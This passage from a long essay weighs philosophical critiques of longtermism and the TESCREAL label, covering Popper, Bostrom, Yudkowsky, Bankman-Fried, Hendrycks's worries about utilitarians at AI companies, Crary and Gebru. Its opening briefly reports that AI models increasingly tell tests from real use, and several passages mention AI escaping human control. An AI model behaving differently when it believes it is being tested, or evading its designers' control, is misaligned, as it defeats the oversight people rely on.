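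Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that February, before the incidents. It found that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control in a lasting way, though they were improving at relevant skills such as working without supervision. It also found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. The experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was.

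Carlsmith's six steps give a rough idea of how much this evidence can show. Suppose the incidents persuade a reader to raise Carlsmith's figure for the difficulty of building safe agents from 40 to 60 percent, and his figure for power-seeking from 65 to 80 percent. The chance of catastrophe rises from about 5 to 9.5 percent. That is a large change based on observing what AI systems do, but the result still depends on the 40 percent Carlsmith gave to the next step, in which the agents gain so much power that humans have none. To kill or permanently overpower humanity, agents would have to obtain weapons or control of vital systems and defeat every attempt to stop them. A break-in at a software company provides very little evidence about whether they could do this.

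## The charge that longtermism is utopian and dangerous

A false belief about the far future does little damage while the people who hold it only write papers and give to charity. Torres mainly fears what they might do, or excuse, if they had power. People have long had the same fear about those who plan perfect societies, and Popper's version of it is the best known.

### Popper on blueprints and piecemeal reform

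In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper distinguished two ways of changing a society. The "utopian engineer" first draws up a blueprint of the ideal society, then judges every measure by whether it brings that society nearer. The "piecemeal engineer" may also have an ideal, but looks for the worst evils people suffer now and fights them one at a time, with reforms small enough to reverse.

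Popper thought the utopian method led to violence even when its followers meant well. Nobody can prove scientifically which ideal is correct, so people with rival ideals end up settling the matter by force. Rebuilding a whole society also takes concentrated power. Rulers who expect the work to hurt many people learn to ignore complaints, so they don't hear about their mistakes. Since they change everything at once, they can't tell which measure caused which result. The work may take generations, and by the end people may no longer want what the founders planned. In his 1947 lecture *Utopia and Violence*, Popper said that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations".

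Torres's version of the argument, in Current Affairs, can be put in four steps:

1. The future could contain an almost unlimited amount of value.
2. We ought to bring about as much value as we can.
3. No right or rule is important enough to outweigh a gain that large.
4. So it can be right to sacrifice people now alive in order to protect that future.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who himself works on the risks of AI, illustrated the danger with a thought experiment in *Here Be Dragons* (2016). The head of the CIA tells the US president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Häggström wrote that a president who had taken Bostrom's argument to heart might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. Even on Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives,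 removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth 100 million lives, which is more than Germany's population of about 84 million.

A longtermist can answer that a nuclear attack on Germany would raise the risk of extinction by far more than one in a million. That is surely true, but it rules out the attack only because nuclear war happens to raise that risk. Anyone who thinks the attack would be monstrous even if it didn't has to reject the second or third step.

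### What Bostrom, Ord and Yudkowsky wrote

Much of the case against longtermists consists of quotations, and several of them read differently in context.

Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008) is a fictional letter to a present-day human from one of their possible futures. The writer never grows old, has left misery behind and speaks for a crowd of possible people, some of them artificial, who are "all dependent on you to make us real". Torres imagines longtermists defending a playground of simulated posthumans "awash in 'the pulsing ecstasy of love'". Bostrom uses the inner phrase when he asks the reader about the best moments of ordinary human life, which also include good talk on a terrace and triumphs among friends. He presents such moments as hints of something much better, so the letter is utopian in the everyday sense. But it contains no political programme, and its writer describes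 the good life so that the reader "may choose it".

Torres also quotes Bostrom as holding that "priority number one, two, three, and four" should be to reduce existential risk. In *Astronomical Waste*, that sentence begins with "For standard utilitarians", and Bostrom limits the paper's main lesson to them too. Torres has replied that the target is the view Bostrom sets out, whatever he personally believes. That reply is fair in a dispute about whether the view is true, but it is weaker support for the charge of danger, because the danger depends on what people accept and would act on.

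Other passages are harder to excuse. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom called the world wars, the Black Death and the 1918 influenza pandemic "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", although he added that they were tragic for the people affected. Elsewhere he described the collapse of global civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to the classification behind such remarks, which ranks disasters that cause mass suffering lower because humanity would survive them. Bostrom was comparing effects on humanity's whole future, and on that scale he is correct. Torres worries that people who get used to thinking on that scale will tolerate future massacres more easily.

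Nick Beckstead wrote in his 2013 dissertation that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He reasoned that richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more, so saving a life there has larger effects on the future. He noted that by ordinary humanitarian standards the two are about equally important. In practice, other things are far from equal, because a few thousand dollars can save a child from malaria and very little in a rich country saves a life for so little money. Still, the passage shows how equal concern for people alive today can weaken when the value of saving them is measured mainly by their effect on the future.

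Torres says Bostrom has argued that pre-emptive violence and global surveillance should remain options. The claim about violence refers to the 2002 paper, which recommends keeping pre-emptive force available as a last resort, for instance against a country about to unleash something that could destroy humanity. The claim about surveillance refers to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been good or mixed, but a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. For example, if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a few malicious people in each country would have been enough to ruin the world. One of the things Bostrom says could save a civilisation in that position is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with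 cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour.

He treats this as a consideration in favour of surveillance but doesn't recommend it. He also warns that building such a system is risky, because a despot could take it over. His argument doesn't depend on the future being enormous. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Someone who cared only about people now living might accept a great deal of surveillance to prevent that. A longtermist has an extra reason to fear such a system, since it could make a tyranny permanent.

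Ord's *The Precipice* comes closer to describing an ideal. Torres objects to its talk of humanity's "vast and glorious" potential. Ord hopes people will eventually settle other stars, and he thinks that keeping humanity forever as it is now might squander most of what it could become. But he puts safety first and leaves the choice of goal to the Long Reflection. He also warns that when a great deal is at stake and others are slow to act, people feel licensed to do whatever it takes, and he says they must never give in to that temptation.

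Yudkowsky wrote the passages that critics find most alarming. In a March 2023 *Time* article, he called for an international ban on large AI training runs, enforced if necessary by an air strike on a rogue data centre. He said that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to uphold the ban. That year someone asked him on Twitter how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AI from surpassing humans. He answered that there should be enough survivors to form a viable population with a sustainable food supply, because there would then be "still a chance of reaching the stars someday". He later deleted the post.

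Yudkowsky believes that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods, everyone will die. Given that belief, a war that killed seven billion people would be less terrible than extinction even if future people didn't matter, because a billion would survive. Most of the answer therefore follows from his forecast. The remark about the stars adds a different reason, and it shows how someone could accept billions of deaths for the sake of a future in space. The forecast is also uncertain, which matters more in deciding whether to kill people than whether to fund research, because a war would kill people even if he was wrong about AI.

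### Whether rights survive such large stakes

The first step in Torres's argument is less secure than either side usually supposes. In Thorstad's model, a high and lasting risk of extinction leaves humanity with an expected future of only a few centuries. But anyone who gives modest weight to the possibility that we are in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall sharply, can still calculate an enormous expected future. It would therefore be unwise to rely on low estimates of what is at stake to keep people from doing terrible things.

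Longtermists can reject the second and third steps. Greaves and MacAskill's thesis about duty applies only to decisions that involve no serious moral prohibition, and in *What We Owe the Future* MacAskill denies that concern for the long term justifies violating people's rights. On this view, an enormous future is a reason to choose one charity or career over another, but it doesn't permit anyone to kill or steal.

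But many people believe that rights may be violated when the alternative is bad enough. Suppose a prohibition may be broken to save a million lives. If 10¹⁴ people may live in the future, any act that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million saves a million lives in expectation. Almost any official responsible for weapons, pandemics or AI could claim to do that much, so an exception meant for rare emergencies would apply to their routine work.

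A longtermist can repair the rule by counting only disasters that the act is very likely to prevent, or by counting only deaths and not people who would never be born. She then has to explain why expected value should guide her donations but not her treatment of other people's rights. A reasonable explanation is that a donor who backs a long shot gives up a benefit she could have provided, while an official who kills for a long shot takes something that belongs to someone else. A longtermist who accepts this no longer believes that only totals matter, so Torres's argument doesn't apply to her.

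Some longtermists appeal to moral uncertainty instead. They argue that nobody can be sure totalism is true, so a sensible person should give some weight to theories that forbid using people as means. Whether this helps depends on how she combines the theories. Suppose she is 90 percent confident in a theory on which killing one innocent person is as bad as losing a million lives, and 10 percent confident in totalism. By killing an innocent person, she could lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. Under totalism, that reduction is worth 100 million lives, or 10 million after she multiplies by her confidence. Under the other theory, the killing is as bad as losing 900,000 lives after the same weighting. Combining the theories this way favours killing, even though she thinks totalism is probably false.

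Greaves and Ord showed in 2017 that this happens quite generally with theories about the value of populations. If we average over the theories, weighted by their probabilities, the answer approaches that of totalism and its close relatives as more lives are at stake, even for someone who thinks those theories unlikely. Bostrom has suggested a different method, in which each theory is given delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. In the example, totalism would have a tenth of the seats and would lose the vote. So moral uncertainty restrains a longtermist who uses something like the parliament, but it can embolden one who averages.

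People who believe the fate of the universe depends on them may also find reasons to make an exception to any constraint they have stated. Yudkowsky argued for strict rules on these grounds in a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, writing that evolution has given us brains that readily mistake our own advantage for the common good. A person who concludes that she must seize power to help everyone should therefore suspect the conclusion and keep to the rule. This is good advice, and she can follow it without giving up any belief about what would be best. But it works only if she follows it even when the case for an exception seems overwhelming, and nobody, including her, can be certain in advance that she will.

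### Preventing disaster without a blueprint

Much longtermist work looks more like Popper's piecemeal reform than like utopian engineering. Someone who tracks asteroids or tests an AI system for dangerous abilities is fighting a particular evil and doesn't need a picture of a perfect world, so people with very different ideals can support this work.

This defence works best for extinction. It is less convincing for existential risk, which Bostrom defines to include the peaceful world without major technical progress that Cremer and Kemp described. Anyone trying to prevent that world would be promoting a particular ideal. Torres's criticism is strongest here, because most people would see nothing wrong with such a world.

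The aim of preventing harm can also justify terrible means. Popper himself thought governments should try to reduce suffering and leave happiness to private effort. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart replied that a ruler who owned a weapon able to kill everyone instantly and painlessly would then have a duty to use it, since nothing else would prevent as much suffering. Bostrom's panopticon is another example, because its only purpose is to stop disasters. We need limits on what we may do to people whether we are pursuing an ideal or preventing a catastrophe.

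Some longtermists now aim to do more than prevent extinction. In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, a guest post for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that making AI go well is a much broader task than making sure it doesn't kill us all. People who take on the broader task have to say what it would mean for AI to go well, and they disagree about that.

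MacAskill's answer is "viatopia", a word he formed from the Latin for "road". It means a society in a good position to reach an excellent future, whatever that turns out to be, whereas a utopia is a finished ideal. A viatopia would have a low risk of catastrophe, many competing moral views, and institutions through which people could reflect and change their minds. Popper would have approved of much of this, since people who don't claim to know what the ideal society is have less reason to silence those who disagree.

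Keeping the options open could nevertheless take a great deal of power. The economist Robin Hanson made this objection to Ord's Long Reflection in 2021. If humanity is to think for centuries before doing anything irreversible, someone has to stop every country, company and group of settlers that would rather not wait. That would require a world authority, and its officials might come to like their position and never declare the reflection over. MacAskill's viatopia would face the same difficulty with anyone who preferred a particular utopia and had the means to build it. It is still safer than a blueprint, but how safe depends on who enforces the waiting and whether anyone can remove them.

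Hopes for AI itself seem more open to Popper's criticism. Bostrom and Tallinn hope that superintelligence will reduce most other risks, and Torres compares it to a god who arrives at the end of a play to solve everyone's problems. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that studies the social effects of algorithms, finds the same hope in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. MacAskill and Moorhouse call it a "tempting plan" to align superintelligent AI and then rely on it to solve our other problems, and say that this makes sense in many cases. AlgorithmWatch adds an example others have used, in which AI makes fusion power commercially viable and environmental problems then resolve themselves.

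MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we can't leave every problem to later AI systems, partly because some problems will arrive first. But the temptation they describe is real. Counting on later systems gives people a reason to put off problems they could work on now, and it stakes a great deal on one enormous, irreversible change. This criticism applies more strongly to people hurrying to build superintelligence than to those who want to slow down, since delay leaves time to find mistakes.

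### Sam Bankman-Fried's reasoning

Bankman-Fried gave the critics a real example. He was a utilitarian before the word "longtermism" existed, went into finance to give his earnings away, and became one of the largest donors to longtermist causes through FTX's Future Fund. FTX secretly passed customers' deposits to Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, about $8 billion of customers' money was missing.

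Bankman-Fried had argued publicly that a donor should take gambles that a selfish investor would refuse. Most people become more cautious as they grow rich, because a second ten billion dollars adds little to one person's life. But he argued that for a donor, the second ten billion might do almost as much good as the first. The argument is stronger for donors to longtermist causes, which could in theory use almost any amount of money.

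In an interview in March 2022, Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world, by creating a second Earth somewhere else, and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, and to keep playing double or nothing. Each round multiplies the expected value of the world by 1.02, so after ten rounds it is 22 percent higher, but the chance that anything still exists is only about 1 in 840. After a hundred rounds the expected value has grown sevenfold, and the world has almost certainly disappeared. Cowen pointed out that Bankman-Fried would end up with nothing. Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead reach "an enormously valuable existence".

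Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been Sam Bankman-Fried's girlfriend, testified at his trial in October 2023. She said he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think utilitarians could justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal". He thought the only rule that mattered was to do whatever would produce the most good, she said. If she was accurate, he accepted the second and third steps of Torres's argument almost word for word.

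Bankman-Fried's motives are still unclear. Days after FTX collapsed, a journalist at *Vox* asked him in a private exchange whether the talk about ethics had been mostly a front. He said yes, but added that it wasn't all a front. He also enjoyed fame, political influence and a luxury home in the Bahamas. Ellison testified under an agreement with prosecutors, but her account of his views fits what he had told Cowen.

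Bankman-Fried's fraud can't show by itself that longtermists are more likely than other people to commit fraud. That would require comparing many longtermists with similar people who reject longtermism, which nobody has done. Bernard Madoff stole more without any theory about the far future. Bankman-Fried's reasoning didn't depend on longtermism either, since a utilitarian who cared only about malaria could have taken the same gambles with customers' deposits.

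The Bankman-Fried case does show that philosophers' thought experiments can influence what people do with real money, contrary to a common reassurance. He had billions of dollars, took the arithmetic literally, said so in public, and kept the admiration of a movement whose leading writers had warned against this. Ord had written in 2020 that a single person acting without integrity could stain the whole cause. Two months before the collapse, Karnofsky wrote in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* that effective altruists had to keep adding moderation to their central idea. Both were right, but neither warning stopped Bankman-Fried. Auditors, a proper board and a rule that kept customers' money separate might have. Organisations that handle large sums or dangerous technology need such checks, however sincere their leaders' principles are.

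### Utilitarians at AI companies

Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, claimed in the online magazine Salon that when leading figures in AI talk about extinction, they are not really concerned with the fate of actual humans. In September 2026 a related accusation, against some people at the AI companies, came from within AI safety. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that in May 2023 published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, as did Hinton. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warned that utilitarians at the companies "imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs" and might risk human extinction to achieve it.

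The argument starts from totalism, which gives a happy machine the same value as an equally happy person. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes an alternative theory of what an agent has reason to care about. In one example, an AI version of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, it compares a billion humans with joyful lives to a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. Hendrycks concludes that utilitarianism seems to demand that we trade our civilisation for theirs.

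By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, digital minds raise the number of lives in a settled Milky Way from 10³⁶ to 10⁴⁵. A totalist would prefer a one-in-a-million chance of the larger number to the certainty of the smaller, because that chance is worth 10³⁹ lives in expectation.

But nobody has to make that choice, because surviving humans could create digital minds later, after learning whether machines can feel anything. By rushing, a totalist would mainly gain time, and on Bostrom's calculation even a small gain in safety is worth a very long delay. If she thinks AIs able to displace us have an even chance of lacking feelings, letting them displace us would halve the value she can expect. So a careful totalist has strong reasons to keep humans alive and in charge for now. Those reasons would weaken if she became sure that the machines were conscious and happy, and that humans would never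 allow many of them to exist. Hendrycks's concern is most plausible for a totalist who is sure of both, because totalism itself would then give her no reason to spare us.

The influential people reported to welcome our replacement are a somewhat different group. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price on people Price calls "cheerful apocalyptics". Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, told Price that it would be OK for humans to give way if they were holding the universe back. The physicist Max Tegmark says that Google's co-founder Larry Page argued in 2015 that digital life was the desirable next step in cosmic evolution. In testimony on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that some people in the industry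 want AI to replace humanity for this sort of reason.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told Price that few people believe this but that those who do are in very influential positions. Sutton and Page, as quoted, appeal to evolution and to making the universe more interesting, rather than to total well-being. Neither statement shows that the utilitarians who work on safety at AI companies would accept extinction. Showing that would require evidence of what those employees believe and how their beliefs have affected decisions about models.

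Effective altruists discussed the article on their forum under the title *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. The person who shared it called it well informed and thought the movement needed an answer ready. One commenter replied that effective altruists worry about human extinction "almost obsessively", and that a utilitarian might want humans to stay in control because AIs may have no well-being, or may suffer. The commenter also complained that Hendrycks treats impartiality as false because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes. Slave owners would also have disliked what impartiality implied for them, which shows that an unwelcome conclusion does not refute a principle. But impartiality required slave owners to stop wronging people, while the conclusion Hendrycks fears would permit the greatest wrong anyone could commit.

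Another commenter pointed out that wanting happy machines is no reason to neglect safety. An AI that escaped its designers' control would pursue whatever goals it had, and these might not include anyone's well-being. A third commenter replied that such an AI might still look after its own well-being very effectively. Nobody yet knows the facts that would settle this disagreement, which gives a utilitarian a reason to wait.

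Hendrycks's own alternative, Eigenism, has attracted stronger criticism than his warning. It is meant to rule out our replacement. Under this theory, each of us should weigh others' well-being by how much of our own pattern of information they share. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, calculates from an appendix to the paper that you would matter to yourself about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger does. Hendrycks describes his estimates as illustrative. The theory also divides concern among copies, so deleting 999 of 1,000 identical AIs is a small loss. Bentham's Bulldog replies that it would then hardly matter if everyone on Earth died, as long as an exact copy of Earth existed elsewhere.

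A person can reject the gamble Hendrycks describes without accepting Eigenism. The eight billion people now alive have a right not to be killed, and an employee of an AI company can respect that right even if she thinks totalism is the best account of which futures are good. She can also support rules that would stop her colleagues from taking such a gamble, in case one of them reasons as Bankman-Fried did.

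## The charge that longtermism is an ideology

Torres and Crary both call longtermism an ideology, and both mean it as an accusation. The word was neutral when the French philosopher Antoine Destutt de Tracy introduced it around 1796 for a "science of ideas" that would study the material conditions in which ideas arise. Marxists later used it for beliefs that make an unjust society look natural, even to the people it harms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conservatives used it for deliberate efforts to reform traditions. Someone who calls longtermism an ideology may therefore be making any of several complaints, and evidence for one may not support another.

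### Neutral and critical senses

Raymond Geuss, a political philosopher at Cambridge, distinguished these uses in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981). In the neutral sense, an ideology is a set of beliefs, values and habits of thought that guides a group. Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, compare such an ideology to a simplified map for travelers that also marks the route they should take. They add that some ideologies do good, including those that encourage people to resist oppression.

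Geuss also distinguished three ways to criticise an ideology. Each needs different evidence:

- An epistemic criticism is that people form, spread or hold on to the beliefs in a faulty way. The critic has to show how members of the group came to believe what they do, and how they treat evidence against it.
- A functional criticism is that the beliefs help to keep unjust arrangements in place. The critic has to show that the arrangements are unjust and that they would be weaker if fewer people held the beliefs.
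- A genetic criticism is that the beliefs have a discreditable origin, such as a motive their holders don't recognise in themselves. The critic has to trace that origin and explain why it should matter to someone deciding whether the beliefs are true.

Critics who make a functional criticism often also say that the beliefs exist because they serve the powerful. The political theorist Jon Elster distrusted explanations of this kind. Rain waters the trees, but it does not fall because the trees need water, and an inventive critic can find a useful function for almost any belief. A good explanation needs a mechanism, and one is easy to suggest for longtermism: rich people pay for ideas that don't threaten them, and the scholars they pay train others who think alike. This could happen without anyone being cynical, but to show that it has happened, a critic would need evidence about grants, hiring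 and what people would otherwise have believed.

### Crary on institutions and donors

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a 2023 article in Radical Philosophy, Crary first criticizes longtermism's method, then builds on this to criticize its function. Longtermists, like effective altruists, assume that a detached observer could measure everyone's well-being and compare the totals. Crary thinks that people who reason this way can't understand what movements against racism or for Indigenous rights are protesting. These movements oppose wrongs that have a history and that particular institutions keep reproducing. An observer who ignores this sees only that some people are worse off than others. Crary thinks the puzzles of population ethics come from the same detachment. In her view, it makes no sense to ask in the abstract whether an additional happy person makes the world better, so longtermists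 who answer "yes" aren't making a meaningful claim.

Her main example is climate change. MacAskill and Ord discuss clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements to cut emissions, all of which fit within existing economic arrangements. They also rank climate change below AI and engineered pandemics because it is less likely to kill everyone. Yet it is already killing people and driving them from their homes, and the harm falls disproportionately on racialised and Indigenous groups that past injustice has left exposed. Crary therefore sees a racist strain in longtermist thinking.

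She argues that this way of thinking suits rich donors because longtermists don't ask whether the economic system that made these donors rich also causes the dangers they pay to prevent, and because donors can see themselves as saviours of the world. She attributes longtermism's success to this fit rather than to the quality of its arguments. She accepts that many longtermists are sincere, but that doesn't answer a functional criticism, since a belief can serve the powerful without anyone intending it to. She considers the suspected fraud at FTX irrelevant to her objection, which would stand even if every longtermist donor obeyed the law. She directs the objection at both the weak and strong forms of longtermism. She also rejects Singer's alternative, in which donors help the future mainly by helping poor people now.

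Critics had made similar objections to effective altruism since at least 2015, when the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Iason Gabriel raised them in a Boston Review forum. Singer and the philosopher Jeff Sebo have defended the movement by arguing that effective altruists can, in principle, study what protest movements achieve and support those movements. Crary answers that effective altruism's detached method itself hinders this.

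The history of utilitarianism suggests that Crary is wrong about what a utilitarian method rules out. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, made the sort of diagnosis she has in mind when he argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that what people called women's nature was largely a product of the laws and upbringing that kept women subordinate.

Crary's claim about what longtermists do in practice is stronger, though the record is mixed. MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business. Crary calls this empty rhetoric because MacAskill then recommends giving to effective charities. Yudkowsky and others want governments to forbid some of the world's richest companies from building the AI products they are counting on, which threatens a great deal of wealth. Crary could correctly reply that banning one technology leaves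 the rest of the economic system as it was, but the same could be said of most environmental laws.

Crary's explanation of longtermism's success is less convincing. She infers it from the fit between the doctrine and its donors' interests, but funding museums, universities or malaria nets suits rich donors too, so the fit can't explain why some of them chose longtermism. The philosopher Joseph Heath doubts such explanations more generally. He argues that ideology isn't needed to explain why people often put up with injustice, because resisting it takes sacrifice and one person's effort makes little difference. Buchanan and Levinson reply that an ideology can keep people from even considering resistance. The best way to test for this effect would be to study students and researchers who have no fortune to protect. If many of them would have worked for economic reform had they never met longtermists,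 Crary is right about the doctrine's influence.

Crary also objects that tax exemptions let foundations spend money that voters could otherwise have controlled, and that foundations have little accountability to the public. This is a good objection, but it applies as much to a foundation that pays for concert halls as to one that pays for AI safety.

### Longtermism as a secular religion

Torres grew up in an evangelical church, left it, and found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, mind and lifespan. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres, now an "ardent apostate", lists what such movements share with Christianity. Believers expect immortality, a paradise without suffering and a heaven they will build in space. Those who die too soon can have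 their bodies frozen in the hope of resurrection. Torres also likens predictions of superhuman AI to the Rapture, and predictions that it will destroy us to the final judgement.

The comparison with Christianity describes the hopes of some transhumanists well. But it is a criticism only if their beliefs are false or held in a faulty way, and a resemblance can't establish either. A doctor with a new treatment for a fatal disease also promises people more life, and we judge her by whether the treatment works. Brennan, a rationalist, makes a different reply in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan points out that atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in that.

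People on opposite sides of the argument about AI make the comparison to religion. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to go faster, blamed those who preach for "an apocalypse cult", although Yudkowsky and most other people in AI safety denounced the attack. Torres places Andreessen in the same religion as Yudkowsky.

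Some evidence suggests that longtermists do not ignore objections as a closed sect might, which makes the comparison less important. Thorstad, Tarsney and Mogensen developed several of the most damaging criticisms of longtermism at the Global Priorities Institute, where Greaves and MacAskill also worked, and *Essays on Longtermism* includes opponents as well as supporters. But the studies by Ahmed and her colleagues and by Navaie give some reason to doubt that outsiders check AI safety research enough. An epistemic criticism is therefore better supported against the institutions that produce this research than against the philosophers who defend longtermism.

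### Seven movements in one acronym

Gebru and Torres made a broader claim in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper that the online journal First Monday published in April 2024. They had coined the acronym while Torres was curating a series of articles on modern eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* The last four letters stand for rationalism (R), effective altruism (EA) and longtermism (L). The first stands for transhumanism, and the others for three related movements:

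- Extropianism was a community of the 1990s whose members discussed AI, copying minds onto computers and a civilisation spread over many planets.
- Singularitarians believe that the "singularity", the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, would be good and that people should help to bring it about.
- Modern cosmists hope that humans will merge with technology and so achieve most of what religions have promised.

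*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, gives four reasons for treating the seven movements as one bundle. First, all of them have close ties to transhumanism, and many people belong to more than one. Second, their members expect the future to bring either utopia or doom. Third, Gebru and Torres find discriminatory attitudes throughout the community and a preoccupation with IQ. Fourth, the movements have great influence in the technology industry, partly through billionaires such as Musk, Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Gebru and Torres support these claims with the leaders' own writings, investigative journalism and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

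Brennan accepts part of this. Yudkowsky thinks AI research should stop and Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives, but their argument depends on both thinking AI is one of the most important technologies ever. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would similarly notice that both take elections for granted. A name for such shared assumptions helps outsiders. But Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a conversation as beliefs that everyone in it holds. It is not unusual for an effective altruist to worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or wanting to settle space. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist.

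The critics have also applied the label very widely. People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023) reported that Gebru wrote that year that Bengio had decided to align himself fully with the bundle, because he had written about "rogue AI" and prominently cited people like Bostrom. Torres includes the effective accelerationists, although the acronym has no letter for them. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, gives Torres's reason, which is that they and the effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. One accelerationist, Andreessen, embraced the label and for a while included the word "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, as Torres (2023) noted in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

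The people in the bundle disagree about whether to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match humans at any intellectual task. Yudkowsky wants governments to prohibit it, the accelerationists want it as soon as possible, and Anthropic is trying to build it while warning about its dangers. Brennan told Religion News Service about parties where half the guests thought the other half were driving humanity extinct. Torres calls these disagreements family disputes among people who agree on nearly everything else. Brennan partly agrees, remarking that Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran. But Brennan also says that Andreessen expects AI to change the world as the internet did, while many AI safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make people immortal.

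The policy disputes don't prove that the seven movements have nothing in common, since people who share a religion also disagree about policy. But if people in the bundle want everything from a ban on AGI to a race to build it, belonging to the bundle can't by itself explain why anyone is racing.

### The race to build AGI

Torres nevertheless argues in the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL* that the race grew out of the movement. On this account, its members want to create posthumans who will spread through the universe, and they think this is probably impossible without AGI. They believe a superintelligent machine could take over designing paradise. They therefore conclude that humanity must build AGI as fast as it can while making sure its makers can control it.

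There is good evidence that these ideas helped start the race. Altman has said Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI and was "critical in the decision" to found OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it gave too little attention to safety. Many of them, and some of their early backers, had ties to effective altruism.

It is harder to show that the same ideas keep the race going. Companies in the United States and China that did not grow out of these circles now build similar systems, and profit and national rivalry could explain why. The ambition is also older than most of the bundle. In 1955 four scientists proposed the Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, on the conjecture that a machine could be made to simulate every feature of intelligence. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account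 ignores many strands in the history of AI. He also called it "highly polemical" and accused Gebru and Torres of using social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres replied that whether their approach is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that people have good reason to be upset about such a powerful and dangerous movement.

Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who wants to build AGI holds these beliefs. Their explanation therefore depends on the founders and funders who set the goal, and it weakens as other investors and governments take over the spending.

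Part of Gebru and Torres's critique doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They argue that a company can present AGI as a safety problem and describe itself as a safety organisation while it releases harmful products, gathers power and avoids blame. Jaiswal also reports their engineering argument that nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, because testers need to know what a product is for. Such systems also need enormous amounts of energy and data, and the environmental damage and unsafe outputs fall mainly on marginalised groups. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with well-defined, limited purposes instead.

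This functional criticism has a clear mechanism, and many people in AI safety would accept much of it. Coxon made a related complaint when he left Anthropic, and Navaie has pointed to limits on how far anyone can safely test such systems. But warnings about extinction don't always help the companies. They may make a chief executive seem responsible, but they also give voters who believe them a strong reason to demand that the company stop.

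### Eugenics and the genetic fallacy

Gebru and Torres trace the race to build AGI back to eugenics. Francis Galton, who founded the eugenics movement in the nineteenth century, wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and those he considered unfit to have fewer. Gebru and Torres distinguish this first wave from a second, which began in the 1990s when new biotechnology made it conceivable to "improve" people within one generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to the University of Fribourg.

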